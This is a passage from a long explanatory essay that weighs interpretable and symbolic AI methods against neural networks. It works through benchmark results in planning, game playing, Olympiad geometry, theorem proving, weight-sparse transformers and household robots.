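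None of the 15 highest-rated entries is a readable model, which suggests that a user who switches to one would win less often. The fifteenth entry is rated 1,349, and a readable model rated just below that would have an expected score of about 22 per cent against RealMLP.

But Elo measures how often a method wins, not by how much. For those 15 entries, switching to the best method for each dataset would typically reduce error by only 6.4 to 9.8 per cent. Even at 9.8 per cent, where the entry gets 100 predictions wrong, the best method would typically still get about 90 wrong. A readable model could lose most of these comparisons and still be nearly as accurate, which is all that Rudin's claim requires. To test the claim, researchers need to compare errors on each dataset rather than ranks.

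They would also need to let people use the readable model as Rudin intends. An analyst who sees a strange jump in the income curve may find that some salaries were entered per month and others per year, correct the column and retrain the model. An automatic benchmark omits this step. Rudin's claim therefore remains plausible for tables with meaningful columns, but a bank should measure the loss on its own data before relying on the claim.

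### What separates the small gaps from the large ones

Knowing a field's exact rules isn't enough to keep an explicit model competitive. People know the rules of chess completely and the physics of the atmosphere very well, yet trained networks now do better at judging chess positions and at most everyday weather forecasts. In both fields, applying the rules in full takes too much computation. Stockfish can't search to the end of the game, and a physics model can't calculate every cloud on a 9 km grid. Both need approximations, and a network trained on enough examples can learn better ones than experts have written. Chess programs can generate millions of these examples, and weather services have decades of them.

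The gaps between explicit and trained models are smaller, or at least less certain, where the inputs already describe what matters and people can write down a good way to weigh it. A loan table has a column for missed payments, and nuPlan gives the distance to the next car. Tables are also often small, so a network has less data to learn from. The advantage of explicit models shrinks when the inputs are pixels or when rare cases make up much of the task.

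It also matters how much of an explicit system is replaced with a trained network. Stockfish's developers replaced the evaluation and kept the search, and ECMWF replaced the forecast step but kept the physics-based estimate of current conditions. A developer can decide component by component, and keep the explicit version wherever a test shows that it performs nearly as well.

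## Language and open-ended work

A developer can keep an explicit component only where one exists. Researchers could test one in chess, weather, driving and tabular data, but most of what people ask of a language model has none. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly 80 per cent of ChatGPT conversations are requests for practical guidance, information or writing. Companies also pay heavily for agents that write software from instructions in English. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher's use of such agents reached $2,400 a day in October, at list prices. Older commercial uses of AI, such as flagging fraudulent payments, start from tables, where readable models may compete.

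To answer an email that reads "Can we push Thursday? Ana lands at noon," a program has to work out that "push" means postpone, that "Thursday" means a meeting on that day, and that Ana's flight is the reason to move it. It also has to write a reply that suits its reader. A symbolic planner could find a new time in milliseconds, but only after someone or something had turned the email into a formal request.

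### Rules for language

The first translation programs used a dictionary, a grammar and a growing list of exceptions, all written by hand. The French word "avocat", for example, means both lawyer and avocado. A programmer might add a rule that picks "avocado" whenever the sentence has a verb for eating. This works for "I ate the avocado", but it turns "I ate with the lawyer" into "I ate with the avocado". Another rule can fix that sentence, but then another exception turns up. Rules did work for narrow subjects. A Canadian system called METEO translated official weather forecasts from 1981 to 2001. The forecasts' small vocabulary and few sentence patterns made this easier.

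Statistical systems replaced most of the rules with counts. They record how often one phrase corresponds to another in millions of sentences that people have translated, then choose a probable combination of phrases for each new sentence. Google switched from Systran's rule-based software to its own statistical system in 2007 and began moving to a neural network in 2016.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) compared a statistical translation system with a neural network. People who knew both languages rated translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). From English to Spanish, the statistical system averaged 4.885, the network 5.428 and human translators 5.504. From Chinese to English, the averages were 3.694, 4.263 and 4.636. The paper is best known for its claim that the network cut errors by 60 per cent on average, where error means the distance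 from the human score. From Chinese to English, this distance fell from 0.942 to 0.373, a drop of 60 per cent. The test used simple sentences without context. It did not include a rule-based system, so it doesn't measure how far such systems had fallen behind.

Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to write down by hand the knowledge that such rules lack. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to express common sense in formal logic, for example that nobody can be in two places at once. By 2017 it had about 24.5 million rules and other assertions, and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. Users can inspect each step of Cyc's reasoning. However, its developers published few scores on tests used for other systems, so its performance is hard to judge.

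In the early 2000s, Cyc's developers and two other teams each encoded 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus, and their systems then answered new questions from Advanced Placement, an American exam for secondary school pupils. *Project Halo* (Friedland, Allen and colleagues, 2004) reports that all three systems did about as well as the median human. But the encoding cost around $10,000 per page, and at that rate a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million. People also translated the exam questions into formal language, so the systems never had to read English.

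### What a rival would have to match

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of the tasks a language model can complete. It pays human experts to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the experts took. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the expert time at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. The model usually works several times faster than the expert.

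Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for five models:

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates, at 16 hours or more. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, so a very capable model fails too few tasks for METR to tell where its limit lies (METR, 2026). The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.6, whose margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee.

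Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half of the time is a low standard for a product, and that the tasks cover only software. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview at about four hours on METR's chart for 80 per cent success. A simple curve through that point and the 50 per cent point at 16 hours is *p* = 1 / (1 + *t*/16), where *t* is the human time in hours. If the curve held for very short tasks, the model would reach 99 per cent at 16/99 of an hour, or about ten minutes. METR does not measure that point, because it would need many more short tasks, so the estimate only illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

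METR's next update, published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update also included work that calls for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

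Success rates are lower on real work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. OpenAI estimates that by October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Naam calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests in OpenAI's data. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, while a researcher's request may depend on an earlier conversation.

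An analyzable system would therefore have to do between a few minutes and a week of varied work from English instructions, depending on whose tasks a customer has in mind and how reliably the system must do them.

### Why a score difference would be meaningless

All the systems METR lists in its measurements are language models. METR's tasks have success criteria that a program can check, so in principle a synthesizer could search for software that meets them. But exhaustive search is already impractical at ten steps, and a task that takes an expert two days may need hundreds of lines of code. Someone would also have to choose the synthesizer's operations and turn the English instructions into a specification.

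Giving the missing system a score of zero would provide no information about symbolic methods, because the performance gap would then equal the network's own score. It would be 46 points for a network that completes 46 per cent of the tasks and 90 points for one that completes 90. Extra computing can't close the gap, because it is a gap in the range of tasks the systems can do. A developer that gives up networks therefore has to count the jobs it can no longer offer.

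Marcus argues that much of the recent progress probably comes from symbolic tools around the language model, such as code interpreters and verification, rather than from larger networks. If he is right, this strengthens the case for mixed systems. It doesn't show that a system can do open-ended language work without a network, because a network still processes the request and selects the tool.

### Networks with most weights set to zero

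The nearest substitute for an explicit language system is a network trained to be readable. In an ordinary (dense) network, each neuron connects to thousands of others and may take part in many unrelated tasks, so it is very hard to follow how the network reaches an answer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI in which most connections are missing. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

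The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tests, each with a choice between two continuations. For each test, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a target error with everything outside it held at its average output. The target was usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86 per cent.

One test asks whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The network does this in two steps:

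1. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later layer uses the first neuron to find where the text began, copies the second neuron's value from that place, and predicts the matching mark.

The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. When the researchers disabled the circuits and left the rest of the network running, performance on the tests collapsed, which is good evidence that the network uses them. On average across the tests, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict Python equally well.

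A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. The researchers realised that a long list should dilute the signal. If two brackets each add 1 to the total, the average is 0.2 over ten tokens (words or pieces of words) but only 0.05 over 40. Tracing the circuit had led them to a fault that ordinary testing could easily have missed. When they tried longer lists, the network did close nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

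### What sparse networks cost

In networks of the same total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues report curves rather than a single figure because the loss depends on how many weights remain. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of remaining weights fixed improves both predictions and readability but requires more computing.

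Sparse models need an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. By Leike's formula, that is an alignment tax of 9,900 to 99,900 per cent. He might accept a hundredfold tax for laboratory research, but these models are far from capable of doing that work.

Better software could recover some of the loss, but much of it comes from the hardware. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply whole blocks of weights at once, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that handle blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the units that could skip the zeros perform about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues argue that even chips designed for sparse networks could not match the density of ordinary ones, because they would need extra wiring to carry each weight separately.

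The method has also not been shown to work at a useful size. The researchers call keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights a challenge, and GPT-3 is thousands of times larger. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, but they hope to build readable models up to GPT-3's level and to use small ones to study dense networks. In an early trial, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translation between the two at every layer. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark.

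Three of the circuits took roughly a researcher-day each to interpret by hand. Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's (2025) Alignment Forum post, asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. The paper acknowledges that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can each be explained, far more than in dense models. It also counts zero weights as trivially explained, which makes almost the whole network "interpretable" when 999 weights in 1,000 are zero. The informative figure is therefore the share of nonzero weights that can be explained.

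### Readable concepts and readable layers

Other designs make a different part of the network readable, often with a much smaller loss in performance. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) insert a layer in which each neuron stands for a named concept, then calculate the answer as a weighted sum of those neurons' values. On standard tests of text classification, such as telling good reviews from bad ones, accuracy was within about a percentage point of an ordinary network's.

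However, the design is readable only from the concept scores onward. Suppose a customer writes, "Lovely, only two hours for cold soup." The network might score "praises the service" at 0.9, with a weight of +2, and "complains about the food" at 0.4, with a weight of −3. The total is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, so the system classifies the review as positive. An inspector can see that the first score is wrong and caused the error, but not why the network missed the sarcasm, because that network is as opaque as any other. To generate text, the design also needs unnamed neurons, because a list of concepts doesn't carry enough information to choose every next word.

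White-box transformers are designed so that the purpose of each layer is clear. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the mathematical goal of compressing the input into a compact and sparse form, and derives each layer as a step towards it. The resulting network, CRATE, classified 70.8 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 72.4 per cent for an ordinary transformer of about the same size (22 million weights). A larger version in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reached 85.1 per cent. The loss of accuracy is small, but the added readability is of little use for most safety purposes, because training still sets the weights that determine how the network classifies a given photograph.

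### From a circuit to a proof

None of these designs guarantees anything about the network's answers. The derivation of CRATE concerns the form of its layers, and a concept layer explains an answer without showing that it is right. A guarantee for the quotation-mark circuit would mean that, for every permitted piece of code, the network scores the matching mark above the other one. Gao and colleagues tested the circuit on examples, holding everything outside it at an average value. In normal use those other parts vary, and some unusual input might make them override the circuit. The researchers say their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which requires parts that supposedly mean the same thing to be interchangeable.

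The bracket circuit also shows the difference. People understand it well enough to know that the network will get long lists wrong, so no one can prove that it always closes lists correctly.

Understanding a circuit can still make a proof easier to find. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of very small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. A proof can always run the network on every possible input, but that quickly becomes too long. The researchers wrote shorter proofs using what they knew about how the network compares numbers, and the more faithful their account of the mechanism, the higher the accuracy they could prove. They also found that small unexplained errors in the weights add up and weaken the result, which is likely to be a greater problem in larger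 networks. Certified robustness is also hard to scale, but both it and the largest-number task have a precisely defined property to prove. Nobody has a complete specification of a good answer to an open-ended question.

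## Neural networks that write or guide symbolic solvers

For tasks with a precise test of success, such as planning, playing board games and proving geometry theorems, a developer can use a neural network for the part that needs ingenuity and a symbolic program for the rest.

Developers combine neural networks with symbolic solvers in two ways. In a network-written system, the network writes something once, such as a heuristic for a planner or the rules of a game, and an ordinary program then runs it as often as necessary. In a mixed system, the network keeps running and proposes steps, such as a new point in a geometry diagram, while a symbolic engine works out whether each one helps, though anyone can check the finished proof without the network. In either case, the harm from a network's mistake depends on what the network supplied. A poor hint usually just wastes time, while a wrong rule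 can invalidate everything the solver calculates from it.

### Heuristics for planners

A general-purpose heuristic applies to any planning domain but can guide search poorly in some, such as Spanner, where each tool can be used only once. An expert can write a better heuristic for each domain by hand, but this is slow.

Before running their contest between planners and language models on 360 new tasks, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used language models to write heuristics in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*. For each of eight domains, they gave a model the domain file, two sample tasks and example heuristics for two other domains, and asked for a heuristic as a Python function. They repeated the request 25 times, tested every function on 99 training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. That function then guided a simple greedy search on 90 new tasks per domain,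 with 30 minutes for each task and no further input from the language model. Many of the new tasks were far larger than the training tasks, with up to 488 blocks in Blocksworld compared with up to 29 in training.

| Heuristic | Origin | Planner's language | Solved, out of 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FF | Experts, for any domain | Python | 243 |
| FF | Experts, for any domain | C++ | 295 |
| Additive | Experts, for any domain | C++ | 324 |
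| WLF-GPR | Statistical training on each domain | C++ | 371 |
| DeepSeek-R1's functions | Language model, for each domain | Python | 373 |

The additive heuristic was the best of the six general-purpose heuristics written in C++. DeepSeek-R1's Python functions beat it even though Python is much slower than C++. The model's 200 functions cost about $6 in total, or 77 cents per domain, but each domain took five to seven hours.

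In Spanner, DeepSeek-R1's function solved 70 of the 90 tasks, while the general-purpose heuristics solved 30 each. The function assigns a separate spanner to each nut and adds a large penalty if a nut is left without one. Its estimates can be far too high. If two spanners lie three steps ahead and two nuts are five steps beyond them, it counts 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 actions for each nut, or 20 in total. The real plan takes 12 because the worker walks those eight steps only once. A greedy search can tolerate this error because it uses the estimates only to rank states. In Floortile, however, DeepSeek-R1's function solved four tasks, while the additive heuristic solved 14.

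The comparison shows that a language model can do an expert's job of writing heuristics for less than a dollar. It covers only single heuristics in a basic search, so it doesn't show that the new functions would beat a complete planner such as LAMA. DeepSeek-R1 also seems more useful in this role than as a planner. Its heuristics solved 52 per cent of these tasks, while the plans it wrote itself solved 44 per cent of the 360 later tasks from the same domains. The two sets of tasks differ, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

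Every plan from this system is valid under the domain file, whatever the heuristic returns, because the search uses only actions whose preconditions hold and stops only when the goal is true. A bad heuristic can make the search slower or the plan longer. In the elevator domain, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic led to plans of up to 1,500 steps, while FF's plans never exceeded 800.

Completeness is less certain because planners commonly discard states that the heuristic rates as infinitely far from the goal. If the heuristic gives that rating to a state from which the goal is reachable, the planner may miss the only plan and wrongly report that none exists. Corrêa and colleagues told the models to write heuristics that return finite values for solvable states but did not prove that the heuristics always do. A user who needs proof that no plan exists should therefore use a planner with a trusted heuristic.

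*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the same idea to planning problems that involve numbers, such as fuel levels, and reports results similar to those of the best numeric planners in many cases. It describes the tasks in ordinary program code, which can express problems that are hard to write in PDDL. An error in that description could still produce a wrong plan, even if the search is good.

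### Intermediate goals

A language model can also suggest an intermediate state for the planner to reach on the way to its goal. If each state offers three actions, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 actions. With a good halfway state, the planner can search for two plans of ten actions instead, which leaves about 118,000 sequences.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Inspire or Predict?*, tested this with a system called LLM4Predict. An ordinary algorithm first splits a task into separate goals and orders them. If the planner Fast Downward can't reach a goal in time, DeepSeek-R1 proposes an intermediate state. LLM4Predict solved 125 of 144 tasks, while Fast Downward alone solved 63. Most of the improvement came from splitting the tasks, which raised the score to 112 without the language model.

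Fast Downward was also a weak baseline, because it had to find shortest plans within three minutes even though any valid plan counted as a solution. In a domain with scrambled names, LLM4Predict solved the same 15 of 30 tasks as Fast Downward. The evidence that the language model helped is therefore 13 extra tasks in two domains.

Yu and colleagues offer a proof that their system's plans are always valid, since the planner checks every part. But when they discuss failures in one domain, they suggest that a detour to a proposed state may undo a goal the plan had already achieved, which makes the combined plan invalid even though each part is correct. Running the plan validator VAL on the complete plan would catch such errors.

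### Game rules written as code

A search uses a heuristic only for guidance, but it relies on a world model to predict what each action does. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model write the world model. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and records of five games played at random, and asked for a Python program that lists the legal moves, updates the game and keeps the score. They tested the program against the records and sent any errors back to the model, with a limit of 500 calls.

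A standard method called Monte Carlo tree search then used the program to choose moves. For each move, it simulated 1,000 possible continuations, spending more of them on options that had turned out well so far. The opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose its moves directly. The code-based player beat or matched it in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented so that the model could not know them from training.

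The results are clearest for the five games without hidden information. Each pair of players played each other 200 times. In the last column, the same kind of search running on the official rules replaces the direct player.

| Game | Wins against Gemini playing directly | Of these, wins by forfeit | Wins and losses against search with the official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 97 / 103 |
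| Generalised tic-tac-toe (invented) | 182 | 0 | 125 / 75 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (195 draws) | 0 | 0 / 0 (all draws) |
| Generalised chess (invented) | 200 | 189 | 67 / 60 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 15 / 185 |

A player forfeits if it makes an illegal move or crashes, and the test didn't show players which moves were legal. The search won at backgammon because Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't follow the rules, but it won at Connect Four by playing better. Newer language models might forfeit less often, which would make the comparison more informative.

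In Lehrach and colleagues' detailed backgammon results, the player using the written rules lost 185 of 200 games to the player using the official ones, even though the written rules had predicted more than 99.9 per cent of test moves correctly. This contradicts their statement that neither player clearly won at any of the games tested. They don't explain the losses. Rare errors in the written rules are one possible cause, but the two players may also have differed in some other way.

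In gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase, the program's rules still got about a quarter of the test transitions wrong after 500 calls, and the program forfeited 94 per cent of its games against the search that used the official rules. In Hand of War, an invented card game, the code-based player lost 118 of 200 games to Gemini playing directly, 50 of them by forfeit.

A program can also pass every test and still lack an important rule. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied a small board game with a tiebreak rule that decides 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without this rule agreed with the true game on every sampled move and on at least 98 per cent of the positions its search visited. But a player equivalent to that program scored 40.4 per cent over 4,800 games, compared with 49.5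 per cent for a player that included the rule.

If a rule comes up in a share *r* of random games, the chance that it appears in none of *N* test games is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. For a rule that comes up in 2.5 per cent of games, this chance is 88 per cent with five test games and 8 per cent with 100. For a rule that comes up in one game in 1,000, it is still 37 per cent with 1,000 test games.

More examples did not solve the problem. The language models correctly encoded the rules they had received in writing but never worked out the missing rule from recorded moves. Better test games can help. Aguilar Martín built a tiny game by hand in which a faulty program passed 8,156 checks and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault.

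*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) likewise limits its claim of strong play from search to cases where the generated rules are correct. A sound search can't protect against wrong rules, just as it can't protect against a faulty domain file. The developer of a game can at least compare the generated program with official software. Someone who asks a language model to describe an electrical grid can check the description only against measurements of the real grid, which may include very few of the rare conditions that matter most for safety.

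### Olympiad geometry

The separate contributions of the network and the symbolic part are clearest in geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary school pupils. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry has a symbolic engine that applies fixed rules to the known facts and solves equations for angles and lengths until it can deduce nothing new. But the engine can't add points to the diagram, which many proofs require.

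Suppose the sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal too. An engine might have only the rule that two separate triangles with the same three side lengths have the same angles. It can't use this rule because the diagram contains only one triangle. If someone adds M, the midpoint of BC, and draws AM, there are two smaller triangles, ABM and ACM. AB equals AC, BM equals CM, and the triangles share the side AM, so the rule applies and the angles at B and C are equal.

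AlphaGeometry combines a symbolic engine with a language model trained on 100 million artificial examples. According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), the engine derives everything it can, the language model proposes a new point to add to the diagram, and the cycle repeats until the engine reaches the conclusion.

Wu's method, a much older algebraic technique, turns the diagram into equations between coordinates. In the same triangle, if B is at (0, 0), C is at (2, 0) and A is at (*x*, *y*), the equal sides mean that *x*² + *y*² = (*x* − 2)² + *y*², which simplifies to *x* = 1. A therefore lies on the line that cuts BC in half at right angles, so the triangle is symmetrical. Harder problems produce much larger systems of equations, and the resulting proofs are difficult for people to read.

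Researchers have compared these methods on 30 IMO problems from 2000 to 2022. Gold medallists would solve 25.9 of them on average.

| System | Uses a neural network? | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic engine alone | No | 15 |
| Wu's method alone | No | 15 |
| Symbolic engine and Wu's method | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 24 |
| Faster engine with random extra points | No | 25 |
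| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | Yes | 27 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 30 |

AlphaGeometry's developers originally reported 25 solutions, but one proof was faulty. The table uses the published figure of 27, which builds on the original 25.

The first comparisons overstated the network's importance. AlphaGeometry's developers had reported that Wu's method solved only ten problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used it to solve 15 on a laptop, 14 of them within five seconds each, although their software could not express four of the problems. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the 15.

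*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced HAGeo, which narrowed the network's advantage further by replacing the language model with a short list of hand-written preferences about which points to add. HAGeo measures an accurate drawing and favours points with some special property, such as a midpoint that also lies on a circle. On a new set of 409 problems, which are harder on average, it solved 263 with 2,048 attempts per problem and 287 with 8,192. AlphaGeometry solved 177.

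HAGeo's engine is also about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, so the gap doesn't measure the hand-written preferences alone. The same engine solved 204 problems using random points and 2,048 attempts. The preferences therefore added 59 problems, and much of the rest of HAGeo's lead probably comes from speed.

AlphaGeometry2 has a stronger language model and a much faster engine than the first version. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solves 84 per cent of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from its predecessor's 54 per cent. AlphaGeometry2 can also handle two names for one point, which makes some hard proofs possible. For example, to show that the crossing point X of two lines lies on a circle, the language model can suggest a point X′ where the first line meets the circle.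 If the engine proves that X′ is also on the second line, then X and X′ are the same point, so X lies on the circle.

The input language limits the scope of AlphaGeometry2, as it does for a planner. The language can express 44 of the 50 problems from those years. The other six involve solid geometry, inequalities or other concepts it has no terms for. The system solves 42 of the 44, but the problems first need translating from English. Gemini translated 33 of the 44 correctly, so a fully automatic system would score lower. A test of AlphaGeometry2 and HAGeo on the same 409 problems would show how much a strong network still adds, but no such result seems to be public.

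AlphaGeometry's faulty proof treated three points as lying on a line without having established that they do. The language model only suggests points, so its suggestions can't make a false deduction valid. Duan and colleagues suspect a programming mistake in AlphaGeometry, and they had an IMO gold medallist check HAGeo's proofs by hand. The guarantee that a proof is valid depends on the geometry engine's code being correct, so the engine's output deserves less trust than a proof that a separate proof checker has accepted.

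### Proofs with and without a checker

Neural theorem provers write proofs in Lean, whose checker catches invalid proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) points out that these systems also depend on this checker during training, because it lets developers generate large numbers of correct examples.

miniF2F, a standard test from 2021, contains 244 test problems from school competitions and mathematics courses. Sledgehammer, the symbolic proof search in Isabelle, solved about 10 per cent of them without a network, and about 21 per cent with some extra hand-written heuristics. In 2025 ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved 99.6 per cent, or all but one. Symbolic search alone is therefore far behind here, unlike in geometry, where a fixed set of rules covers most of the reasoning.

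Harder tests leave more room for improvement. In December 2025 ByteDance reported that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 88 per cent of PutnamBench, which draws on an American undergraduate competition. It solved 80 per cent of a graduate-level set and 33 per cent of a doctoral-level set.

A proof that a neural network writes and Lean accepts is as sound as one that a mathematician wrote in Lean. As with verified code, the remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what its author meant.

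Language models can now compete at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) without a formal proof checker. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof, which writes proofs that can be checked in Lean, and AlphaGeometry2 together finished one point below the gold medal threshold. A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model both reached gold level with proofs in ordinary language. Each received full marks on five of the six problems.

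A system therefore no longer needs the checker to score highly in this contest, but somebody still has to read the proofs. Experts can read five solutions by each contestant, but not the 1.6 million lines of proof behind the verified xv6 operating system. A developer who drops the formal step no longer has to translate problems into Lean, but then has to find mistakes in plausible English.

### Searching for algorithms

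AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to improve programs. A person supplies an initial program and code that scores each candidate. The language models propose changes, the code scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. The final program runs without a neural network.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for a method from 1969. The reduction grows with larger tables, because a program can divide each table into blocks and apply the same method again within them. For tables of 1,024 rows and columns, using the method at five levels cuts the number of multiplications by nearly 10 per cent, from 49⁵ (about 282 million) to 48⁵ (about 255 million). This count leaves out additions and the time spent moving data.

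Anyone can prove this method correct for every possible pair of tables by multiplying out its formulas and comparing the result with the definition of the product.

AlphaEvolve also wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which the company says recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of its computing resources. Engineers can read the rule, but the evidence that it works comes from simulations and use. If the mix of jobs changes, the rule may waste capacity, and Google would have to measure its effect again.

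## Robots that combine neural perception with symbolic planning

Unlike a geometry or game-playing program, which starts from a complete description of its problem, a robot has to build its own description from camera images and then carry out its plan with an arm that can drop things. Many robotics researchers train one neural network to do all of this. Others use networks for seeing and moving and put a symbolic planner between them.

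### One network for everything

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that maps camera images and a plain-language instruction to a robot's movements. Developers usually start from a network that already connects images with text, then train it to imitate recordings of successful movements. The VLA outputs a short series of movements, the robot makes them, and the VLA uses fresh images to calculate the next series. The VLA pi-0.5 has 3.5 billion weights.

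A VLA needs no written list of objects or actions, so it can attempt anything that people can demonstrate. But it gives an engineer nothing to check before the arm moves. Small errors also add up, as they do in driving planners that imitate people. *SkipVLA* (Agrawal, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps.

### The mixed design

Suppose someone asks a household robot to heat a bowl of soup. In a mixed system, a vision network first turns the camera images into facts, such as "the bowl is on the counter". A symbolic planner then finds a plan, using an action model such as a PDDL domain file. Finally, a controller, which is often another trained network, turns each action into movements. Errors can enter at every stage:

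| Part | In the example | Possible error | Can anyone check it before the robot moves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision network | The bowl is on the counter and contains no metal | It misses a spoon in the soup | Only by looking again |
| Action model | Switching on the microwave requires a closed door and no metal inside | The rule about metal is missing | Yes, by reading it |
| Planner | Open the door, pick up the bowl, put it in, close the door, switch on | A programming mistake | Yes, with a plan validator |
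| Controller | Arm and gripper movements | The bowl tips over | Usually not |

If the network misses the spoon in the microwave, the robot switches the microwave on, even though the planner's plan obeys the rule about metal and the plan validator VAL accepts it.

### Household tasks in simulation

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of this kind in two household simulators. A vision-language model explores the rooms, choosing where to go and what to open, while an ordinary program records the facts. The program accepts a claim such as "the apple is in the fridge" only if several viewpoints support it or the robot confirms it by handling the object.

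A language model then writes the plan one token at a time. The action model blocks every token that could not continue a permitted action, and a tree search compares the remaining plans using standard planning heuristics. The tests covered 200 tasks in VirtualHome, such as loading a dishwasher, and 134 in ALFWorld, such as cooling an object and putting it away. The baselines were models that chose each action directly from the current image.

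| System | Model | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Qwen3.5, 4 billion weights | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Mixed | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Mixed | Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Direct | Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Direct | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Direct | Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Direct | Gemini-3-Flash | 91.0% | 50.8% |

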